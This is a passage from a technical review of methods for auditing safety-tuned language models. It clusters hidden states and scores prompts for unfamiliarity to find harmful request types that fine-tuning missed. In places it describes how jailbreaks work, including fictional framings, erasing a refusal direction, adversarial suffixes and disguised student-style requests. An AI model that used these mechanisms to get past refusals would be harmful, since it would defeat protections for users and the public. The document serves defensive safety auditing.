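If three directions have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, the first accounts for 81/91, or 89%, of the total squared strength. One direction is therefore enough to meet a threshold of 85%, but a threshold of 95% requires two.

In the later layers, the strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker ones matched features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting. The sixth direction at layer 14 was active on prompts that combined an imagined scenario with a demand that the reply open agreeably. When the researchers erased it, the tuned model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks built on this pattern but still refused the others. A single refusal score would not have shown this link.

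Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the shift leaves out anything the model could already represent, such as toxic content. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late in pre-training modestly steer the finished chat model, so some of the representation of harm comes from that stage. Pan and colleagues also started from an instruction-tuned model that already refused many requests, so their shift reflects only the additional training.

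If fine-tuning had no effect on several missed request types, their shifts in hidden state would all be close to zero, and clustering the shifts would group these requests with each other and with unaffected harmless prompts. A large shift is also ambiguous, because it can occur even if the model learned nothing new about the request. Reblitz-Richardson found that supervised fine-tuning turned a set of directions for moral content in OLMo-3 by about 40 degrees, which would move a component 10 units long by about 7 units. An auditor with both checkpoints can instead cluster the raw hidden states and then compare the average shift of each cluster.

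### Choosing a layer

The most useful layer depends on the type of request the auditor hopes to find. Khindkar and Povarova looked at the features most associated with harmful requests at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The layer 9 features mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while the layer 31 features concerned apologies and safety warnings. Clusters from the earlier layer would probably reflect the request, and those from the later layer the response.

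How easily a prompt's language can be identified from the hidden states varies even more with depth. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) trained a classifier to do this on a multilingual model. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, fell to 40% at layer 11, and recovered to 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. In an early layer, clustering might separate Welsh questions from English ones regardless of subject. In a middle layer, it might group them by subject, which would let the auditor compare refusal rates between languages within a cluster.

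Whether a model refuses may also become fixed at a particular depth. Reblitz-Richardson replaced internal signals from a harmful request with those from a closely matched harmless one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the refusal signal in layers below 15 but had no consistent effect at layer 16. In OLMo-3, the replacement still had an effect at the layer used to measure the refusal direction. A layer number that works for one model may therefore be too late for another, even when both have 32 layers.

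Researchers often choose a layer by how well they can steer refusal from it. Joad and colleagues steered from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Qwen-7B, but used layer 12 of the same Llama model to erase a direction. Since the best layer can differ between two interventions on one model, there is little reason to assume that either layer is best for clustering.

A better test uses request types the auditor already knows. The auditor labels some prompts by subject, language and format, and for each layer counts how many of a prompt's nearest neighbours have the same label. With ten neighbours per prompt, one layer might average 8 matches for subject and 2 for language, while another might average 3 for subject and 9 for language. Since an unknown request type could depend on either, using both layers is safer than using only the one with the higher total. The auditor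 should choose the layers before looking for missed requests, because otherwise it is easy to keep trying layers until an interesting cluster appears.

Work on detecting harmful prompts also supports using several layers. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports up to 99% accuracy from small classifiers on intermediate layers, even when the model went on to comply. Its detector combines layers. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) argues that existing guard models lose useful information by using only the last layer. However, these detectors learned from labelled examples, while a clustering algorithm has no labels to indicate which of the extra dimensions to ignore.

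### Scaling the hidden states

Distances between hidden states depend on the scale of their values as well as on what they represent. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that the change accompanying refusal has a length of 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. If an auditor concatenated the hidden states from these layers and two prompts differed by those amounts, layer 4 would contribute less than 0.1% of the squared distance between the prompts. The layers therefore need rescaling before the auditor combines them.

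Within one layer, the auditor can standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose two prompts differ by 6 in one coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 6, and by 2 in another, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. Before standardising, the first coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared distance between the prompts across these two coordinates. After standardising, the differences are 1 and 4, and the second coordinate accounts for 94%.

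This can make a large difference to safety clusters. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lay among the dimensions with the least variation, so ordinary distances may barely reflect it. *Whitening* goes further than standardising and gives every direction equal variance, including combinations of coordinates:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Whitening can reveal a weak signal, but it amplifies directions that contain only noise too. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of Reblitz-Richardson's results, the separation between refusal and moral judgement, passed its threshold only after whitening. With a few hundred prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix can't even be inverted without further adjustment, so it is sensible to reduce the dimensions with PCA first. A cluster that appears both with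 and without standardising is more convincing than one that depends on the scaling.

### Topic, language and prompt length

Even with good scaling, the clusters may reflect topic, language or length more than safety. Averaging hidden states over a prompt makes length a particular problem. If the variation between tokens were independent, averages over 5 tokens would have ten times the standard deviation of averages over 500. Long prompts would be close together and short ones spread out, so a density-based algorithm could label the long ones a cluster and the short ones noise. Real tokens aren't independent, but the effect can remain. Using a single token avoids the averaging, though long prompts can still differ from short ones in other ways.

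The auditor can check for these effects by calculating how well language, subject or length alone predicts the clusters. The auditor can then correct for length by comparing prompts of similar length, and for language by subtracting each language's average hidden state from the hidden states of its prompts. Ideally, the prompts in every language should cover the same mixture of subjects. If the Welsh prompts are mostly harmful and the English prompts mostly harmless, subtracting the averages will also remove some of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

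But safety fine-tuning may miss a request type because of its language or format. Suppose the bookshop's Welsh questions lie 8 units from the matching English ones, all in the same direction. Without adjustment, the Welsh questions can form their own cluster, and the assistant usually answers them. After the auditor subtracts each language's average, the Welsh and English questions about the murderer lie together, and the assistant refuses some and answers others. The unadjusted clustering makes the Welsh questions easy to find, and the adjusted one shows that language separates the answered from the refused among questions on the same subject. An auditor who runs only the adjusted clustering and looks for clusters with a low overall refusal rate could overlook the Welsh questions.

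## Clustering the prompts and ranking the clusters

Having chosen a layer, a token position and a scaling, an auditor can run the search in seven steps:

1. Assemble a broad pool of prompts.
2. Extract one hidden state per prompt and reduce its dimensions.
3. Cluster the reduced hidden states.
4. Repeat the clustering with other random seeds and settings.
5. Sample the model's answers.
6. Label a few prompts in each cluster as harmful or harmless.
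7. Rank the clusters by their share of harmful prompts, their refusal rate and their distance from the training data.

No published study appears to have run all seven steps on a safety-tuned language model. Most of the evidence on how well they might work comes from research on systematic errors in image and text classifiers.

### From a pool of prompts to labelled clusters

Clustering can only find request types that are in the pool of prompts. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call this a major limitation of their error-finding method. A broad pool would combine public collections of harmful requests with translations, unusual formats, and harmless requests on the same subjects. Developers can also draw on real use. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic clusters summaries of conversations with its Claude models. After removing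 near-duplicates, the auditor should set aside perhaps a third of the prompts to check the findings later.

The hidden states needn't take up much space. Storing 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of 20,000 prompts, from one token at one layer, takes about 160 megabytes. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) covered many layers and tokens, and needed 5.2 terabytes for 8,000 prompts.

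PCA is the usual way to reduce the dimensions. UMAP, a nonlinear alternative, is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that UMAP showed much clearer clusters than PCA on photographs of faces. But UMAP can also create gaps that the original data doesn't have, so it is worth trying both.

Besides k-means and HDBSCAN, the auditor could use a *Gaussian mixture model*, which fits a separate centre, spread and shape to each cluster and gives every prompt a probability of belonging to each one. This suits long, thin groups such as the refused inputs in Jain and colleagues' artificial language. Like k-means, it needs the number of clusters in advance. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding errors in classifiers, uses a Gaussian mixture model and tunes the number of clusters.

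A language model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so the auditor should sample several answers per prompt. Another language model usually judges whether each answer is a refusal, and its mistakes can create a false cluster. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested three models as agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system, with instructions that concealed a data theft. For one family of attacks, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but the sandbox recorded no network commands. The agents had described the malicious script without running it. An auditor who trusted the judge would have ranked this harmless behaviour as one of the worst failures.

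To estimate the share of harmful prompts in each cluster, people could label 20 random prompts per cluster, which is 1,000 prompts for 50 clusters. If 16 of the 20 are harmful, the estimate is 80%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Random sampling works poorly when harmful prompts are rare. If they make up 3% of a cluster, a sample of 20 has a 54% chance of containing none. The auditor can reduce this risk by also labelling the prompts that score highest on a harmfulness direction.

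Reading the prompts also lets the auditor describe each cluster. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which clusters the risk categories of existing safety datasets, names its clusters automatically from words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, had a language model name groups of text, then showed it the names with examples so it could correct a name or reject a group. They still had to rewrite some names by hand.

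### Repeating the clustering

K-means results depend on the starting centres, UMAP results on the random seed, and HDBSCAN results on the minimum cluster size. *PsychoSafe* chooses its HDBSCAN settings by comparing the number of clusters and the share of points labelled as noise, but neither number shows whether the same prompts stay grouped together when the seed, starting centres or settings change.

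The *adjusted Rand index* is a common measure of how closely two clusterings agree. It is based on how many pairs of points both clusterings put together or both keep apart. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Saban repeated the clustering in *FailureScope* on 50 random resamples of the tasks and got an average score of 0.99.

An average over the entire pool can hide an unstable cluster, especially a small one, so it is better to directly check the cluster that interests the auditor. Suppose it has 150 prompts, and the most similar cluster in another run has 160, of which 130 are the same. Together they contain 180 different prompts, so their overlap is 130/180, or 72%. If the overlap stays high across twenty runs, the cluster doesn't depend on the random seed. If it falls to 20% in half of them, the auditor should at least be cautious about describing the cluster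 as a request type.

The number of clusters is harder to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.864 between language models' error rates and their number of failure clusters, and treats that number as a sign of how varied a model's failures are. But a model that fails more often gives the algorithm more failures to cluster, which could raise the number of clusters even if those failures are no more varied.

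### Better than chance but poorly separated

Stable clusters can still run into one another. The *silhouette score* measures separation. For each point $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the score for a clustering is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, about 0 when points lie between clusters, and negative when points are closer to another cluster than to their own. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful prompt at (4, 6) is 2.8 units from the other harmful prompt and 5.5 on average from the two harmless ones, so it scores 0.49.

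Saban's experiment shows why cluster separation and chance need different tests. Saban took 2,664 questions and programming tasks that 18 language models had attempted, and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. Each task's vector consisted mainly of the 18 models' passes and failures, with a small contribution from the task's wording. These vectors aren't hidden states, but the same statistics apply. UMAP and HDBSCAN produced 25 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.119. At that score, if the nearest other cluster is 10 units from a typical point, the members of the point's own cluster are 8.8 units away.

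To check whether such a low score could be due to chance, Saban ran a *permutation test* on a rerun of the clustering, which had 23 clusters and scored 0.140. The test shuffled each model's results among the tasks, which kept the model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. None of the 1,000 shuffled datasets scored as high, and their average was −0.085. By this test, the groups aren't due to chance, but they are still poorly separated. The p-value measures how surprising the score would be without a shared pattern of failure, not the distance between clusters.

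The test is also weaker than it looks, because Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of reclustering the shuffled data. If 100 points are evenly spaced along a line, k-means with two clusters cuts the line in half, and the silhouette score is about 0.6. If we keep the labels and shuffle the positions, the score drops to around zero every time, so the test would indicate two clusters where there are none. A fairer test would recluster each shuffled dataset. Saban chose not to because of the computation required, but an auditor with 20,000 reduced hidden states could probably do a hundred such runs.

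The same problem arises when someone clusters data and then tests whether the clusters differ. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) illustrates it with points from a single bell-shaped distribution, where the differences come from the clustering itself. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) explains that new data doesn't automatically solve the problem, because someone still has to assign the new points to clusters. On the evenly spaced line, new points assigned to the nearer centre would again form two groups with very different averages. Statisticians have developed corrected tests, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends them to clusters of a neural network's internal features.

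This problem affects refusal rates less, because the algorithm forms the clusters without using the model's answers. But the problem returns if the auditor tries many clusterings and keeps the one with the most striking refusal rate.

Silhouette scores also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In *FailureScope*, 55.2% of the entries were missing because 12 of the models had results for only three of the six benchmarks. Filling each gap with the model's average gave a score of 0.119. Filling the gaps with zeros gave 10 clusters and a score of 0.774, probably in part because tasks with the same missing entries became artificially similar. An auditor who chose the setting by silhouette score alone could get clusters that reflect how the data was collected.

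Poorly separated clusters can still be useful. Saban used them to choose 50 tasks for finding a new model's weakest areas. The resulting ranking of weaknesses correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. The advantage disappeared with larger samples, and at 500 tasks, three other selection methods did better. For a safety audit, a low silhouette score mainly means that a cluster's edges are somewhat arbitrary, so the auditor should also test prompts just outside it.

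### Ranking clusters: an invented example

Suppose an audit sorts 20,000 prompts into 50 clusters. One cluster contains 120 harmful prompts, and the model refuses 30 of them (25%), compared with 85% of the harmful prompts in the other clusters.

The 120 prompts are a sample of the requests that might belong to this cluster, so the true refusal rate is uncertain. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 120} \approx 0.04$. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the observed 25%, from roughly 17% to 33%, so even its upper end is far below 85%.

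Testing 50 clusters requires a stricter threshold than testing one. If all 50 had an ordinary refusal rate and the auditor used the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/50 = 0.001, and lowers that chance to about 5%. The example cluster easily meets the corrected threshold. At a true refusal rate of 85%, we would expect 102 refusals, give or take about 4, and the model refused 30 times. A cluster with 12 harmful prompts and 7 refusals would meet the usual threshold but not the corrected one, because the probability of 7 or fewer refusals is about 0.024.

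These calculations assume the prompts are independent. If the 120 prompts were 12 requests, each worded ten ways, and the model refused either all or none of the wordings of each request, the evidence would amount to 3 refusals out of 12. The interval would widen to roughly 9% to 53%.

*EvalTree* (2025) uses a similar test to find language models' weaknesses. It arranges test questions in a tree of increasingly specific skills and checks at each branch whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold. It also examines the smaller branches, because a model that seems weak at algebra may be weak only at abstract algebra. An auditor could split clusters the same way, though every split adds tests.

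Once the auditor knows which low refusal rates are unlikely to be due to chance, the clusters still need to be ranked. The table adds three more invented clusters, and its fourth column multiplies the number of harmful prompts answered by the share answered. This follows PlaneSpot, an error-finding method that ranks groups by their error rate times their number of errors (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*).

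| Cluster | Harmful prompts | Refused | Answered × share answered | Average distance to nearest safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 150 (80%) | 30 (25%) | 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 | 9 |
| B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 (20%) | 64 × 0.80 = 51.2 | 3 |
| C | 1,000 of 1,100 (91%) | 850 (85%) | 150 × 0.15 = 22.5 | 3 |
| D | 12 of 400 (3%) | 3 (25%) | 9 × 0.75 = 6.8 | 8 |

Cluster C has the most answered harmful prompts, but only because it is large. Its refusal rate is the same as elsewhere. Cluster B has the lowest refusal rate but is close to existing safety examples, so the safety data may already cover it. Cluster A is the best candidate for a missed request type, since the model usually answers the harmful prompts in it and they are far from the safety data.

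Ranking by harmful share would put cluster D last, although the model refuses its harmful prompts as rarely as those in cluster A. Harmful requests disguised as code could produce a cluster like D if they were grouped with harmless programming questions. A low harmful share is therefore a poor reason to discard a cluster. The share is more useful for deciding how many prompts to label.

The cluster at the top of the list will often look worse than it is, because the auditor picked it for its extreme result. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of photographs showing zebras and people together. An algorithm that returned only the 10% it mislabels would make its accuracy on these photographs look like 0%. To check for this problem, the auditor can describe cluster A in words, find prompts that fit the description among those set aside at the start,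 and measure the refusal rate again on those prompts.

### Families too small or too scattered to form a cluster

Now suppose the same pool of 20,000 contains ten related harmful prompts, all of which the model answers. If HDBSCAN has a minimum cluster size of 25, it can't give the ten their own cluster, so it will label them as noise or include them in a larger one. K-means has no minimum size, but with 50 clusters averaging 400 prompts, it will probably group the ten with other prompts, and they would hardly change that cluster's refusal rate.

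The family of ten requests, all answered, would pass the statistical test if it formed a cluster. If the model normally refused 85% of such requests, the probability of its answering all ten would be about 6 in a billion. With a minimum cluster size of 5, the pool could produce at most 4,000 clusters, for which the threshold would be 0.0000125. A family of five, all answered, would not pass, because the probability would be about 0.00008.

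A lower minimum size also produces more clusters to label, and many of them may disappear when the auditor changes the seed. The auditor can also read the answered prompts that HDBSCAN labels as noise and write twenty variants of each. If the model answers most of the variants, the auditor has found a family that the original pool was too small to show. A map of the prompts may also help. Plumb and colleagues could clearly see some known problem groups in two-dimensional maps of several image datasets, but many were small or oddly shaped, and a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return them.

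A missed request type can also be large but scattered across many clusters. Welsh questions could fall into twenty clusters by subject, with too few in each to change its refusal rate much. Tjuatja and Neubig avoid this by using SAE features instead of clusters. A text can have many features, so one about both Welsh and murderers can belong to both a Welsh group and a murder group. They used this method to find the kinds of text to which one language model gave a higher probability than another, including comparisons of models before and after post-training. An auditor might adapt it to compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning, though Tjuatja and Neubig measured word prediction, not refusal.

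### The record on image and text classifiers

A *slice* is a group of inputs with something in common, and *slice discovery* is the search for slices on which a model makes many errors. Plumb and colleagues call these high-error slices *blindspots*.

Much of this work follows *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which converts each image into a vector with a model trained to match images to text. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors together with the classifier's predictions and the correct labels, and finds words that describe each group. In tests on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known problem slice (a group of images on which the classifier does poorly), *Domino* found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had unreliable labels, and in others the classifier had relied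 on a misleading association, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs in X-rays.

Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark, SpotCheck, in which they knew every blindspot. It consists of simple artificial images in which a classifier must detect whether there is a square. They gave the classifier one to three blindspots by mislabelling all the training images that had certain combinations of features. A method counts as discovering a blindspot if the groups that lie mostly inside it together contain at least 80% of its images. They ran a similar test with real photographs and a threshold of 50%. The table also includes results from Yu and colleagues, who used Domino's benchmark to compare several methods with their own, MCSD.

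| Method | Blindspots discovered, artificial images | Blindspots discovered, real photographs | Top ten images that belong to the known slice, rare slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | – |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 29% |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 53% |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 18% |
| MCSD | – | – | 61% |

PlaneSpot did best in both of Plumb and colleagues' tests and worst on rare slices in Domino's benchmark, so success on one collection of errors is a poor guide to success on another. The methods found fewer blindspots when a classifier had several, often because they merged two into one group, and most had more trouble with narrowly defined ones. Settings that performed equally well on average found different blindspots, which is a reason to run an audit at several settings even when one looks best.

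Wang and colleagues clustered *influence embeddings*, short vectors that summarise estimates of how much each training example affected the model's error on a given test example. Errors on test examples with similar embeddings have similar causes in the training data. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, k-means on these embeddings discovered 91% of the blindspots, DBSCAN discovered 92%, and spectral clustering, which groups points by their links to near neighbours, discovered 89%. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered little once the vectors were informative. However, 15% of the groups returned with k-means didn't match any blindspot, about twice the rate for PlaneSpot in the same comparison.

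Influence embeddings seem well suited to finding coverage gaps because they link errors to training data, but calculating them requires the training data and the correct answers, which an outside auditor doesn't have. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a text classifier that sorts news articles by subject. One cluster contained 45 business stories, all of which the classifier had put under world news. Many of them named countries. Another contained 139 articles, mostly labelled as science and technology, that the classifier had put under business. The original labels may have been wrong, since many of the articles were about technology companies. Likewise, if a safety audit finds a cluster of prompts that were labelled harmful but that the model answered, the prompts could be harmless and the labels wrong.

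Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, used the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, or SAE features computed from them, to predict which comments in a toxic-language dataset belonged to a slice that people had defined. Their algorithm repeatedly selected the comments with the least certain predictions for labeling. It needed only 2% to 10% of the available membership labels to do about as well as with all of them. In the best case, it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels, on a slice based on whether readers disagreed with a comment. Accuracy can overstate a classifier's performance when a slice is small. If 15% of comments belonged to the slice, always predicting "no" would be 85% accurate. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices about readers' reactions, probably because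 the comments about identity had more distinctive vocabulary.

This method requires someone to already have an idea of what belongs in a slice, so it is suited to completing a slice rather than discovering one. An auditor could use it to find more examples of a missed request type after clustering has turned up the first few. By analogy, types defined by subject or language should be easier to complete than those defined by a subtle way of asking.

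People also have to interpret the clusters correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline of randomly chosen errors. The participants described where they thought the model failed, and the researchers tested each description on new images. Groups from the two algorithms led to more correct descriptions than random errors did. But a description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. In the bookshop example, one auditor might describe a cluster as questions in Welsh and another as questions about murderers. Testing the assistant on new prompts of each kind would show which description predicts its failures.

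### How far this carries over to refusal

Slice discovery on classifiers starts with the correct answer for every example, so the errors are known. An auditor of a language model has to judge whether each request is harmful and whether each answer is a refusal, and both judgements add mistakes. SpotCheck's blindspots also differ from missed request types because they came from training images with the wrong labels, which is similar to safety data that teaches a model to comply. Domino's rare slices are closer to a coverage gap, but they still made up 1% to 10% of their class, whereas a missed request type may be absent from the safety data altogether.

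The discovery rates of about 0.9 come from artificial images of a few simple shapes. On real photographs, the best method in Plumb and colleagues' tests discovered about half of the blindspots, even with a looser threshold. Prompts vary in more ways than photographs of animals, so a safety audit would probably discover a smaller share. The lessons about method probably carry over better than the rates, in particular that rare groups are easy to miss and that algorithms merge separate problems.

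*Manifold of Failure* (2026) comes close to the full procedure for language models. It maps unsafe behaviour on a grid of prompt characteristics, using a score for how far a model departs from safe behaviour. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 grid cells with results were above the threshold for unsafe behaviour. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 146 of 227 were above it, and for GPT-5-Mini none were. A ranking of clusters would be most useful for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, whose safe and unsafe regions are mixed. If a model fails almost everywhere, the clusters with the lowest refusal rates are little help in finding gaps in its training.

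The closest match on a safety-tuned model's hidden states is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat. They used four sets of 200 prompts: ordinary questions, rewordings of those questions, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. According to the project's web page, *Cluster Analysis Experiment*, they took the hidden state of the last token, normalised it, reduced it with PCA and ran k-means. At layer 4, the harmful requests with and without the added strings were in the same cluster. By layer 31, they were in separate clusters, and the ordinary questions and their rewordings formed a third.

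This is encouraging because the attack prompts formed their own cluster, whereas in the artificial language they were mixed in with harmless ones. But Zhou and colleagues knew the four sets in advance and used the clusters to motivate a study of test coverage. They didn't look for unknown request types, measure refusal rates by cluster or rank the clusters. Their task was also much easier than an audit, because each set made up a quarter of the prompts. The invented family of ten prompts makes up only 0.05% of its pool.

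## Separating unfamiliar requests from harmful ones

An auditor who ranks clusters by their distance from the safety data treats unfamiliar requests as likely gaps. The auditor can also score single prompts, including those in families too small to form a cluster, by their distance from a reference set and read the highest scorers first. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It can overlook requests that the safety fine-tuning missed, because they often look ordinary in the hidden states.

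### Two measures of unfamiliarity

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a prompt is from the average of the reference set, allowing for how much the reference prompts vary in each direction. If their hidden states have average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a prompt with hidden state $h$ scores

$$D_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

which is the length of the vector after whitening. Suppose the reference prompts have two-dimensional hidden states centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation between the two. Prompts at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the centre. The prompt at (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{16/16} = 1$, which is unremarkable, while the one at (0, 4) has a distance of $\sqrt{16/1} = 4$.

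The other common score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference prompt, $h_{(k)}$:

$$D_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can disagree completely. In the earlier coverage example, the reference prompts lay at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. A new prompt at 6 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, so it looks typical even though it lies in the empty space between two groups. With $k$ = 2, its nearest-neighbour distance is 4, compared with 0.5 for a prompt at 1.5. Fitting a separate average and covariance to each cluster would also show that the prompt at 6 is unusual, since it is about six standard deviations from the centre of either group.

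A single stray reference prompt can distort nearest-neighbour distances. If the reference set also contained a prompt at 6.5, the distance at $k$ = 1 would fall to 0.5 and the new prompt would look familiar. At $k$ = 2 the distance would still be 4. A larger $k$ protects against strays, but it can also make a new prompt look unfamiliar when it is close to a small, genuine group of reference prompts.

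The meaning of either score depends on the reference set. A plain English request for help with a burglary resembles requests in most safety data but is unusual among everyday prompts. An auditor looking for coverage gaps needs to use the safety data as the reference, or a public dataset in its place. Designers of detectors often use harmless prompts instead, because they want to block every harmful request, including those the model would already refuse.

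### Modelling ordinary prompts

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind, called T3. They fitted it to about 40,000 ordinary prompts from public instruction datasets, with no harmful examples. T3 passes each prompt through three separate sentence encoders, smaller models that turn a text into a single vector, instead of using the hidden states of the model it protects. It then calculates four numbers for each encoder.

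| Number | What T3 calculates for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the prompt lies in any reference prompt's neighbourhood |
| Density | How many reference prompts' neighbourhoods contain it |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own neighbourhood |
| Coverage | Whether its own neighbourhood contains any reference prompt |

Each prompt's neighbourhood extends to the $k$-th nearest other prompt in its own set, reference or test. T3 learns what the 12 numbers normally look like for safe prompts, using either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. It then flags prompts whose numbers don't fit that pattern.

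The table compares the SVM version with the two simpler scores. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt is scored as more unusual than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Benchmark | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Nearest neighbour, AUROC | T3, AUROC | T3, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 3.5% |
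| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues define the error rate as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but they seem to have used a different definition in their results. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, they report 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but doesn't match any whole number out of 1,500. The reported rate therefore appears to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. Lower is better under either definition,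 but a reader planning for false alarms would need to know which one applies.

Both versions of T3 did far better on offensive language than on harmful requests. Offensive posts differ from ordinary instructions in vocabulary and style, whereas a harmful request can be a short, polite question. On HarmBench, a version of Llama Guard 3 had an error rate of 36%, lower than either version of T3.

T3's advantage over the simpler scores comes largely from comparing test prompts with one another. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the two numbers calculated using the test prompts' own neighbourhoods, the error rate on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

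The result then depends on which test prompts arrive together. With the reference prompts again at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 and $k$ = 1, a test prompt at 20 can count as either covered or uncovered. If another test prompt is at 20.5, the neighbourhood of the prompt at 20 has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts, so the prompt counts as uncovered. If the other test prompts are at 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the radius is 18.5 and the neighbourhood contains four reference prompts, so the prompt counts as covered. Precision and density would still mark it as unusual, but coverage alone would not.

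T3 benefits when a benchmark supplies hundreds of similar harmful prompts at once, because it is then in effect detecting a dense group far from the reference data, much as a clustering algorithm would. An auditor with a large pool may see the same benefit if the pool contains many examples of a missed request type. The benefit would be smaller for a type with only ten examples.

### Harmful but ordinary, harmless but new

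On AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and BeaverTails, both simple scores had AUROCs below 0.5, rating harmful requests as *more* typical than safe prompts on average. This is direct evidence against the assumption that harmful requests look unfamiliar. One possible reason is that ordinary instructions vary widely, from poems to spreadsheet formulas, while benchmark requests are mostly short sentences of similar form that lie closer to the middle of the distribution. An auditor who read only the most unusual prompts would find fewer harmful requests than one who read the same number at random.

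These scores came from sentence encoders, and a chat model's hidden states might separate the prompts better. But in Jain and colleagues' artificial language, the requests missing from the safety data lay close to safe inputs in the model's own internal vectors. A missed request type differs from the safety data by definition, but it may differ in only one respect, such as a single task token. That difference can easily have little effect on a distance computed over thousands of coordinates.

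Ganguly and colleagues also found a case where unfamiliarity gave no information about harm. They used the preferred responses in HH-RLHF as the reference and tried to detect the rejected ones, but T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. The paired responses often differed by only a few words, and the preferred ones contained a lot of profanity. The researchers blame the reference data and argue that T3 works when the safe examples are properly curated.

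One experiment tested T3 on 46 requests from HILL, an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. After learning from 1,250 safe prompts in Dolly, a general instruction dataset, T3 separated the HILL requests from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Because the safe test prompts also came from Dolly, the experiment doesn't show whether T3 would flag a real student who asked about chemistry in the same style.

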